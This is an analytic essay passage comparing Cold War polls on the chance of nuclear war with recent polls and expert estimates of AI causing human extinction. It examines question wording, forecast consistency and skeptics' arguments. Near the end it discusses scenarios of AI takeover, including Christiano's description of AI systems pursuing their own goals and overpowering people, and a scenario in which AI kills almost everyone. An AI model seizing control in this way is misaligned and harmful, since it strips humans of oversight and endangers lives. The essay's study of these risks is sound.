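The defense also applies only to conditional forecasts, such as Snow's forecast of what would happen without a treaty. Gallup asked for the unconditional chance of a world war within ten years, so a respondent who expected protest and diplomacy to reduce the danger should already have allowed for that in the answer. Someone who thought war had an even chance only if nobody acted should have answered below 5.

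### What can be scored without a war

Subjective estimates can contradict each other or the evidence even when nobody knows the right answer. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that there is no way to judge between them.

Estimates for different time windows can be checked for consistency by comparing the yearly risks they imply. For anyone who expects to live at least ten more years, the chance of war within a lifetime can't be lower than the chance within ten years. Hellman points out that a risk of 1 percent a year gives a child born today more than a 50 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war over an 85-year life. A constant 50 percent per decade gives that child a 99.7 percent chance. Anyone who gave even odds for both ten years and a lifetime must have thought that nearly all the danger lay in the next decade, or else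 had not connected the two answers. Pollsters could easily have tested for this by asking the same people both questions, but they rarely did.

Disagreement among forecasters sets a minimum for their error. If they all have the same evidence about the same event, there is one best estimate, and their average squared distance from it can't be smaller than the variance of their answers. In Senator Lugar's 2005 survey, the standard deviation was about 26 points, so the experts' typical (root-mean-square) error was at least that large, whatever the right number was. Experts with different information could reasonably disagree, but secret knowledge is unlikely to explain answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent. The same criticism applies to the spread between countries in Gallup's polls, with more allowance for translation and for what each public had heard.

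We can also check how an estimate changes over time, because quiet years alone should lower it only slowly. Someone at the end of 1983 who thought the risk was equally likely to be 50 or 10 percent per decade would have given 30 percent overall. Six years of peace should have lowered that only to about 26 percent. Good news could justify a larger fall, and Gorbachev provided plenty of it. A large rise needs bad news, so the unexplained jump in Gallup's figure in the autumn of 1959 seems unjustified.

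## AI extinction polls of the 2020s beside the nuclear polls

Few pollsters have asked the public the same question about AI and human extinction more than once. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. YouGov began the most useful series on extinction in April 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. It asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 percent.

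The total fell to 43 percent in YouGov's November 2023 poll and to 36 percent in a poll that ended on December 3, 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It rose again between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the latest results, from September 2026, when 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned, compared with 42 and 45 percent in 2023. The simple average of the two groups rose from 43.5 to 52.5 percent, so national concern is probably at or near its highest level so far, unless moderates have become much less worried.

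The fall between 2023 and 2024 happened while AI systems were improving quickly, much as nuclear war faded as a public issue in the 1960s while the arsenals grew. Some of the fall may not be real, because the order of the questions could have raised the first figure. In April 2023 the extinction question came third, after one about an open letter in which technology leaders had called for a pause in AI development because of "profound risks to society and humanity". By late 2024 people had also seen another year and a half of chatbots without a disaster, which could reasonably have reassured them a little.

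### Concern and likelihood

During the Cold War, Gallup asked people how likely a world war was, while YouGov asks how concerned they are about AI causing human extinction. A person can be very concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because they find even a 1 percent chance intolerable. In the nuclear polls, answers about likelihood and concern often differed.

Polls on whether AI is likely to wipe out humanity have produced very different results. In late October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo (Android Central, 2025), and 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Seven months later, The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end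 humanity and don't care*, 2026). The share probably did not halve in that time, since other polls suggest that worry was growing. The samples differed, and "destroy humanity" may sound less final than "extinct", since a ruined civilization could count as the first but not the second.

Another YouGov poll, from April 2023, is the closest thing to a fair comparison with nuclear fears because the same people rated both dangers on the same scale. Seventy percent thought nuclear weapons were likely to end the human race, compared with 44 percent for AI.

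The table sets the main polls side by side. All the samples are American, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Poll and sample | Event | Time limit | Answers offered | Called it likely | Worried | Fair match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, adults, 1986 | World war | 10 years | 0 to 10 | 49% (5 or higher) | – | None among AI polls |
| Gallup, adults, 1983 | Nuclear war | 10 years | Words | Between a quarter and a half | – | Loose, with the 2023 ten-year AI question |
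| Michigan, high school seniors, 1982 | Nuclear or biological annihilation | Lifetime | Agree or disagree | 35% of boys, 36% of girls | 31% of boys "often" | None |
| Time, adults, December 1983 | Nuclear war | None | A lot, a little, not at all | – | 60% "a lot" | None; AI polls offer degrees of concern |
| YouGov, adults, April 2023 | Nuclear weapons end the human race | None given | Words | 70% | More than for AI | Yes, with the next row |
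| YouGov, adults, April 2023 | AI ends the human race | None given | Words | 44% | Nearly half | Yes, with the row above |
| Adults, 2023 | AI causes extinction | 10 or 50 years | Words | 9% or 22% (at least "moderately") | – | Loose, with Gallup 1983 |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 adults, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | None given | Words | 53% | – | None |
| Jain, 3,008 registered voters, mid-2026 | AI causes extinction | None given | Words | 27% | – | None |
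| Quinnipiac, adults, September 2026 | AI threatens human survival | None given | Words | – | 73% | None; concern only |

The 53 percent in the Yahoo poll of October 2025 is not directly comparable with the 52 percent of Americans who told Gallup at the end of 1983 that a world war was at least as likely as not, because Gallup gave respondents a ten-year limit and a numbered scale, and the Yahoo poll had neither. A time limit makes a large difference. In the 2023 survey with two time limits, 9 percent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, compared with 22 percent within fifty. If those figures are any guide, far fewer Americans expected AI to cause extinction within a decade than had expected nuclear war within a decade in 1983. Even this comparison is loose, because extinction is a much bigger event than a nuclear war.

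People seem to give higher answers about any danger when the question has no time limit. In 2023, 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear weapons were likely to wipe out humanity, yet in YouGov's 2025 poll only 46 percent expected their country to fight any nuclear war at all within ten years.

### How the question changes the answer

The largest known effect of question format on extinction estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 912 college graduates as a comparison group for its 2022 forecasting tournament. The graduates, recruited through the paid-study website Prolific, were asked for percentages and gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up survey of the same people in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger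 on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers gave them a list of about ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The first median for AI was 2%, or 1 in 50, so it fell by a factor of 600,000. The median for any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. If the new answers are taken literally, the median respondent thought AI was a third as likely to wipe out humanity this century as a given baby was to become president.

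The design leaves the cause of the drop uncertain. The researchers changed the answer format and the examples at the same time. Everyone also answered in the same order, and no separate group answered the percentage question twice. Some people may have thought harder the second time. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to percentages or odds, with or without examples, much as Plous used separate groups for his nuclear questions.

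Karger's team later removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. They apparently meant "as unlikely as anything here", so their number depended on which events were listed. The same problem affects high numbers. Karger paraphrases an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI extinction and then put the chance at perhaps 15 percent. She apparently considered this low, though it is more than seven times the public's first median.

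The 1 in 30 million answer depended on its examples at least as much as the 2 percent answer depended on its format, so it shouldn't be treated as the public's real belief and the 2 percent as a mistake. Someone whose estimate can shift by a factor of 600,000 doesn't have a settled estimate to report. Karger had not yet tried the examples on experts or superforecasters, so it is unknown how far their estimates would move.

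Gallup's 0-to-10 scale would have hidden all of this, because 2 percent and 1 in 30 million both round to 0. The scale works for people who think a danger has a sizable chance of happening, but it can't separate those who think it improbable from those who think it practically impossible.

The wording of a question affects AI researchers' answers too. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and gave participants one of three versions of an extinction question. The median chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 percent, with or without a limit of a hundred years. It was 10 percent when the question specified that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. That is a narrower event, since AI might also cause extinction in other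 ways, such as people deliberately using it to build weapons, so it can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause. Describing a particular route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The medians may also exaggerate the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a fairly small shift in answers can move the median from 5 to 10.

The public also seems willing to call incompatible futures likely. In the Yahoo survey, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Since these shares total 124 percent, at least 24 percent of respondents called both likely. An AI could perhaps escape control without being more intelligent than people, but many respondents may have chosen "somewhat likely" for anything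 they could imagine happening.

News coverage can make a mild poll answer sound stronger. In mid-September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in a new poll saw at least a moderate risk of this. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described what appears to be the same result as fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), which covered a Politico poll that week, used an even stronger word. Someone could call a 5 percent chance of extinction a "moderate risk" without being terrified.

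### Researchers and forecasters

AI researchers and professional forecasters give numbers, which makes their answers easier to compare. The figures below cover different events, and most are medians.

| Group | Event caused by AI | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
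| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential security, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between May 19 and June 10. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For the rapid scenario, the median chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 800 million people was 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. That is about 0.2 percent a year until the middle of the century and 0.1 percent afterward.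 Nuclear experts in 2024 also gave about 0.2 percent a year, but for a nuclear catastrophe killing 10 million people.

Selection affects these numbers a great deal. The 59 summit attendees included leading figures in AI safety, and the people most worried about a danger often end up working on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher figure from the audience at a Harvard talk, with a median of about 50 percent beforehand and about 70 percent afterward. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. The paper lists several possible reasons for the gap, including that the audience had chosen to come. The audience also picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and their question included an added remark about "unimpeded" development. The researchers had answered more than two years earlier,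 when AI was much less capable. The rise during the event could reflect good arguments, social pressure or both.

Well-informed people disagree about AI risk as widely as they did about nuclear war. In a later project by the same institute, eleven or so people on each side spent 50 to 100 hours on the question. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the figures were 40 and 30 percent. Much of the dispute was apparently about timing, which can't be seen in a poll without a time limit. The participants also named events before 2030 that would change their minds, but Rodriguez and Harris report that even the most informative event was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

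Online forecasters' estimates fall in the same range. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5 percent in March 2026 for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. The paper quotes a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because nobody will collect points for correctly predicting extinction. The same incentive would apply to forecasts of a nuclear war that killed everyone.

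The public is less pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median was 70 percent among superforecasters, 62 percent among experts and 35 percent among the public. Human extinction would count as such an event, so the 35 percent is hard to reconcile with the Yahoo poll, where most people thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The simplest explanation is that people who call extinction "somewhat likely" often don't mean a probability above 50 percent, though some respondents may have been thinking of a date after 2050.

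### News and incidents

In September 2026 alarming news about AI arrived suddenly, as news of the Korean airliner had in 1983. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused the two companies of acting irresponsibly. SmarterArticles reports that within days a senior safety researcher at one of the companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. One in ten over ten years is about 1 percent a year, roughly the chance of nuclear war that people in Pittsburgh had implied in 1983.

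Several polls followed within weeks. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The total, 73 percent, is much higher than any YouGov figure, but "could potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than "will cause the end". Without an August poll with the same wording, nobody can tell how much of the 73 percent was due to the warnings. Pollsters also rushed to ask about nuclear war when it was in the news, so both sets of polls cover alarming periods more than quiet ones.

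Quinnipiac University found in September that 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. If the warnings had simply made people more negative about AI in general, this figure should have risen too. *The Day After* likewise changed some views of nuclear war but not others.

The share of people who say they are concerned about AI also depends on the format of the question. In a YouGov poll around the start of April 2026, Americans could choose as many words as they liked to describe their feelings about advances in AI. Fifty-four percent chose "cautious", and fewer than half, 47 percent, chose "concerned".

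### Gender, age, party and country

The clearest change since 2023 is the political divide in concern about AI ending humanity. Liberals and conservatives were almost equally concerned in 2023, when a poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute found that 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. By September 2026 liberals were 17 points more concerned than conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap on a broader question, with 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

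Donald Trump's return to office may explain part of this, since recent polls suggest that Americans are more likely to expect nuclear war when the other party holds the presidency. But conservatives' concern about AI stayed level when their own side took power. The gap also predates the September warnings. In March 2026, YouGov found 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That question did not mention AI, so it can't show whether the gap on AI widened between March and September.

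Gender differences resemble those in the nuclear polls, although the best figures are not about extinction. The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, reports Pew findings that 68 percent of women and 58 percent of men think AI is moving too fast. Clearer Thinking studied a range of worries about AI and found that demographic and similar characteristics explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern. Women were modestly more concerned than men, and political views made no significant difference. It is hard to find published figures on whether women also think AI extinction is more likely, which was the disputed question for nuclear war.

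There is even less evidence on age. Younger adults seemed more concerned than older ones in YouGov's first poll, but it would take a question with a fixed date to test whether they are more pessimistic about the same period. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has surveyed a panel of randomly recruited adults twice this year, with results by party, age and use of AI. Repeated surveys like these would make the group comparisons far more reliable if they included a question on the likelihood of extinction.

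Almost no AI polling compares countries as Gallup's 1986 poll did in thirty-three of them. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry rose in Britain too after the September warnings. But YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) had asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect", which measures neither concern nor likelihood. Someone could reasonably call a 2 percent chance realistic. Until pollsters use the same wording in many countries at the same time, nobody can check whether AI estimates vary as much between countries facing the same danger as the nuclear estimates did.

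### A danger that few people put first

In Jain's poll, 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. When worry about nuclear war peaked in December 1983, 18 percent of Americans named it as the country's top concern, even though they could choose only one. The AI poll came before the warnings of September 2026, which may have raised the figure since.

In that poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI extinction likely. Twenty-five percent of all voters thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and also gave AI that priority. Voters who expected extinction were therefore barely more likely to prioritize AI, since roughly 7 percent of them did, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Fiske would probably have found this pattern familiar. These voters may hold a real belief that rarely comes to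 mind, or they may have said "likely" without meaning much by it, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone.

AI also ranks low when people compare possible causes of extinction. In a British survey that had respondents name the three most likely causes without a list, 9 percent mentioned AI, compared with 42 percent for nuclear and similar weapons and 58 percent for climate change. In August 2025 YouGov let Americans choose up to three causes from a list. Nuclear war still came first, with 55 percent, though four decades had passed since the alarm of the early 1980s and the world had about a fifth as many warheads as it did then.

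## The argument that AI doom numbers repeat nuclear fear

Ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, the political scientist John Mueller argued that people had heard warnings like Coxon's before. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) quotes the prominent international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau, who said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war" and that nothing could prevent it. The Cold War then ended peacefully. According to Mueller, alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and when those fears faded they were left with AI.

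Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a similar list, which starts with nuclear war and goes on to pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Pinker had already listed fears of nuclear war and of robots together in an essay adapted from his 2018 book. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) takes its title from a comic song about nuclear war that Tom Lehrer sang in 1959. It attacks the blogger Scott Alexander for putting the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such odds "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026).

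People who fear AI also cite nuclear war, but as an example of a danger that deserved to be taken seriously. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The skeptics don't set out their argument step by step, but it seems to run like this:

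1. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war rose and fell with the public mood.
2. They turned out to be much too high.
3. People arrive at AI doom numbers in the same way.
4. So we should heavily discount the AI numbers.

### What the nuclear record supports

People facing the same danger gave very different estimates of the chance of nuclear war, which is the best evidence that something besides danger shaped those estimates. But this doesn't show that dread produced them. *The Day After* made nuclear war look more dreadful without clearly making it seem more likely. Expectations also often changed most when relations between the superpowers actually changed, and tension between them was evidence of danger as well as a source of dread.

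Morgenthau's forecast was wrong, since he called war inevitable and said the international system could not survive for long. The public's estimates are harder to fault. One decade without war is only slight evidence against a 50 percent chance, and a whole Cold War without a nuclear war is unsurprising if the chance was 10 percent per decade.

That matters because many estimates of AI doom are closer to 10 percent than to 50. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Palladium's list of failed predictions is also weak evidence against an estimate of around 10 percent. If each of the four earlier dangers had carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of escaping all four would have been 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

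Mueller complains that if no catastrophe happens, people who gave it a 10 percent chance can claim they were "90 percent right". He has a point, because survival is only weak evidence against an estimate that low. But he also quotes with approval a New York Times editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If governments restrained nuclear weapons partly because people were alarmed, the absence of nuclear war doesn't show that the alarm was mistaken.

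### Where the AI numbers come from

Some people who give doom numbers describe them much as skeptics do. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20 percent within twenty years. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. That would make it similar to the "fifty-fifty" that people give pollsters when they have no idea. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that the numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them.

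But an estimate can have reasons behind it without having data. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues that each generation of AI models has been more intelligent than the last and that nobody has a good argument for where this will stop, so at some point AI will pass human intelligence. He was replying to Pinker (2026). *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

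So far, Alexander has been more accurate than Pinker about the pace of progress. In 2023 Pinker doubted that chatbots would improve exponentially, and by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But an argument about what AI will be able to do doesn't give the probability that a more intelligent AI would kill everyone, so Alexander's odds must also depend on judgments that are much harder to check. He has put the chance at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another, which suggests that his reasons support "a substantial chance" better than they support any particular number.

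Other critics suspect that the warnings are marketing. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Alexander's reply answers the charge of marketing well, but it is weaker against the charge that mood shapes the numbers, because academics can share a mood with their colleagues in industry.

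Whether AI numbers arise in the same way as the nuclear ones depends on who gives them. Someone who ticks "somewhat likely" in an online poll is in much the same position as someone Gallup asked about world war. A researcher who can name the steps to disaster, and who revises the number when one of them becomes more or less likely, arrives at the number differently, even if it is rough.

### What a discount would do

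Even if a doom number expresses only feeling, that doesn't show that the danger is small. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent and then hears a frightened stranger say 20 percent. If the stranger's number is worthless, the reader has no reason to raise the 2 percent estimate, but no reason to lower it either.

Feelings can also follow from beliefs. Émile Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, uses the term "existential mood" for a public mood that arises from people's assumptions about how likely extinction is and how soon it could happen. On Torres's account in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026), the public may be gloomy because it has taken in some evidence, and its gloom is then as well founded as that evidence.

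Low numbers deserve the same suspicion as high ones. A Harvard professor who had worked for almost forty years to prevent nuclear war complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that Pinker "taps into the need we all have to reassure ourselves". Inattention can also keep worry low. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that his "anxiety of choice" had always been climate change and that he had thought much less about extinction from AI. He decided to think it through only after agreeing to advise a new institute for AI safety.

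Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, also shows how much a small probability can matter. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a reader who thinks 10 percent is ten times too high still accepts a 1 percent chance, which means about 80 million expected deaths.

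### A technology that keeps changing

After August 1945, people knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, and the chance of nuclear war depended mainly on the intentions of a few governments. With AI, by contrast, the technology itself changes within months. Forty-five years without a nuclear war are evidence about the danger from nuclear weapons, even though that danger varied. The absence of an AI takeover in the four years since the release of ChatGPT is poor evidence about the danger from far more capable systems.

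Skeptics can use the same difference in their favor. Nobody has seen an AI take over a country, let alone wipe out humanity. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls global nuclear war "the progenitor of today's imaginary catastrophes" and treats it as the only one that posed a real threat to humanity's existence. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and suggests nuclear winter as a closer comparison. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter either, so estimates of both dangers must come from models and arguments. This is a reason for wide uncertainty about AI, but not for thinking that the doom numbers are too high or too low.

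The other important difference is that people can keep checking forecasts about AI against events. During the Cold War, there was little to check forecasts against except the absence of war. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Philip Tetlock began studying expert forecasts in the 1980s because respected analysts disagreed so deeply about how the Cold War was going. Forecasters of AI now give figures for test scores and company revenues that can be checked within a year or two.

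### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored eighteen months of these forecasts in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and only the leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. These are some of the results:

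| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

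Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters on the first two questions. The people who expected the fastest progress came closer. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027 and later kills almost everyone. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

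If high AI forecasts were generally the product of excitement or fear, they should have been too high. Mostly they were too low. This counts against dismissing people who expect rapid progress, but it doesn't settle whether they are right about catastrophe, because none of Todd's questions was about one. A doom number for a given date is roughly

(chance that powerful enough AI exists by then) × (chance of catastrophe if it does)

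Suppose that in early 2025 a worried forecaster and a skeptic both gave a 20 percent chance of such AI by 2030. If it arrived, the forecaster saw a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and the skeptic saw 1 percent, so their doom numbers were 8 percent and 0.2 percent. If Todd's results persuade both to raise their chance of such AI to 50 percent, their doom numbers rise to 20 percent and 0.5 percent. Both are now two and a half times as high, but the forecaster's is still forty times the skeptic's.

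The speed of progress matters even less for forecasts that run to 2100. A superforecaster who used to expect powerful AI in 2050 and now expects it in 2030 had already included most of the danger in the earlier forecast.

Todd's misses are also less independent than they look, because he attributes many of his own to the single mistake of doubting that the faster progress after 2024 would continue. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Capabilities grew faster than expected, but their economic effects did not, and a catastrophe would be an effect of AI rather than a capability. Even a forecaster with an excellent record on ordinary questions may do badly on stranger ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats this as an open problem for AI forecasting systems, which now match or beat the best humans on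 ordinary questions.

### Five questions for a doom number

The nuclear polls and the AI numbers have similar flaws, and a reader can check for most of them with five questions.

- Which event does the number cover? wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave "maybe 20%" for AI disrupting normal life within a year. That includes death and enslavement, but also the effects of a major war, so it isn't a chance of extinction.
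- By when? Hubinger said "within the next decade", but Shendruk restated this as "by 2030", which more than doubles the yearly risk. Pinker mentions 2027 right after Alexander's odds of extinction, although the killing in *AI 2027* comes in mid-2030.
- How did someone ask for it? A scale, a list of examples or an "if" in the question can change the answer enormously.
- What has changed it, and what would? A number that moves only with the headlines deserves less weight than one that moves with evidence the person can name.
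- How does the person act on it?

Paul Christiano's warning of November 2026 is a good test case. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and in September he had joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the American military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes this definition under a subheading that says AI will "probably kill most of us". Christiano's opening statement made the weaker claim that it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 50 percent, and a takeover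 would have a 50 percent chance of killing most people, the chance of most people dying from a takeover is 25 percent.

Christiano found it hard to say what "high" meant. He called the risk "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down. His forecast is therefore conditional, as C. P. Snow's was in 1960. At a constant rate, his estimate is about 21 percent a year, three times the yearly risk implied by even odds of a world war within ten years.

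A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano described the risk for the coming year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers go ahead at full speed. This fits the coin flip reasonably well, especially since he had said in Toronto that much of the risk lay beyond the first year. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If only a superintelligent AI could take over, his numbers imply that one built that year would have a more than 30 percent chance of doing so. Critics can now dispute either the chance of superintelligence or the chance that it would take over, which they couldn't do with a Gallup respondent's 5.

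Paul Christiano's estimates have risen a great deal. In an April 2023 LessWrong post, summarized by the Longterm Wiki, he put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, an earlier interview, describes his expectations for very powerful AI as relatively modest, with a 15 percent chance of it by 2030. He bases the change on public evidence. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, about faster progress at Anthropic.

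This evidence is mainly about the speed of AI progress. Faster progress could bring a takeover sooner, but it doesn't by itself make one more likely in the long run. To get from 22 percent overall to about 50 percent within three years, Christiano must also think the world will handle powerful AI badly if it arrives this soon. He gives reasons for that, such as companies' weak security and immature methods of assessing risk, but these reasons depend more on judgment than a count of solved problems does.

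Part of his forecast can be checked over the coming year. If no takeover happens, that will favor an estimate of 1 percent over his 10 percent by only 1.1 to 1. Whether superintelligence arrives will be stronger evidence. If it arrives within the year, that will favor his estimate of one in three over a skeptic's 2 percent by about 17 to 1. If it doesn't arrive even though nobody slowed down, that will favor the skeptic's estimate by about 1.5 to 1.

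Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months. He admits that few people share this view, and he said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. His conduct fits his estimate, as the antinuclear activists' conduct fit theirs, but that doesn't show the estimate is right. Someone who wants a pause also has a reason to stress the danger.

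It is harder to tell from ordinary behavior whether someone believes a doom number. In September The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether it still made sense to pay into a pension. It does, because the saver has a 90 percent chance of needing the money. Saving for retirement is therefore consistent with sincerely believing in a 10 percent chance of extinction.
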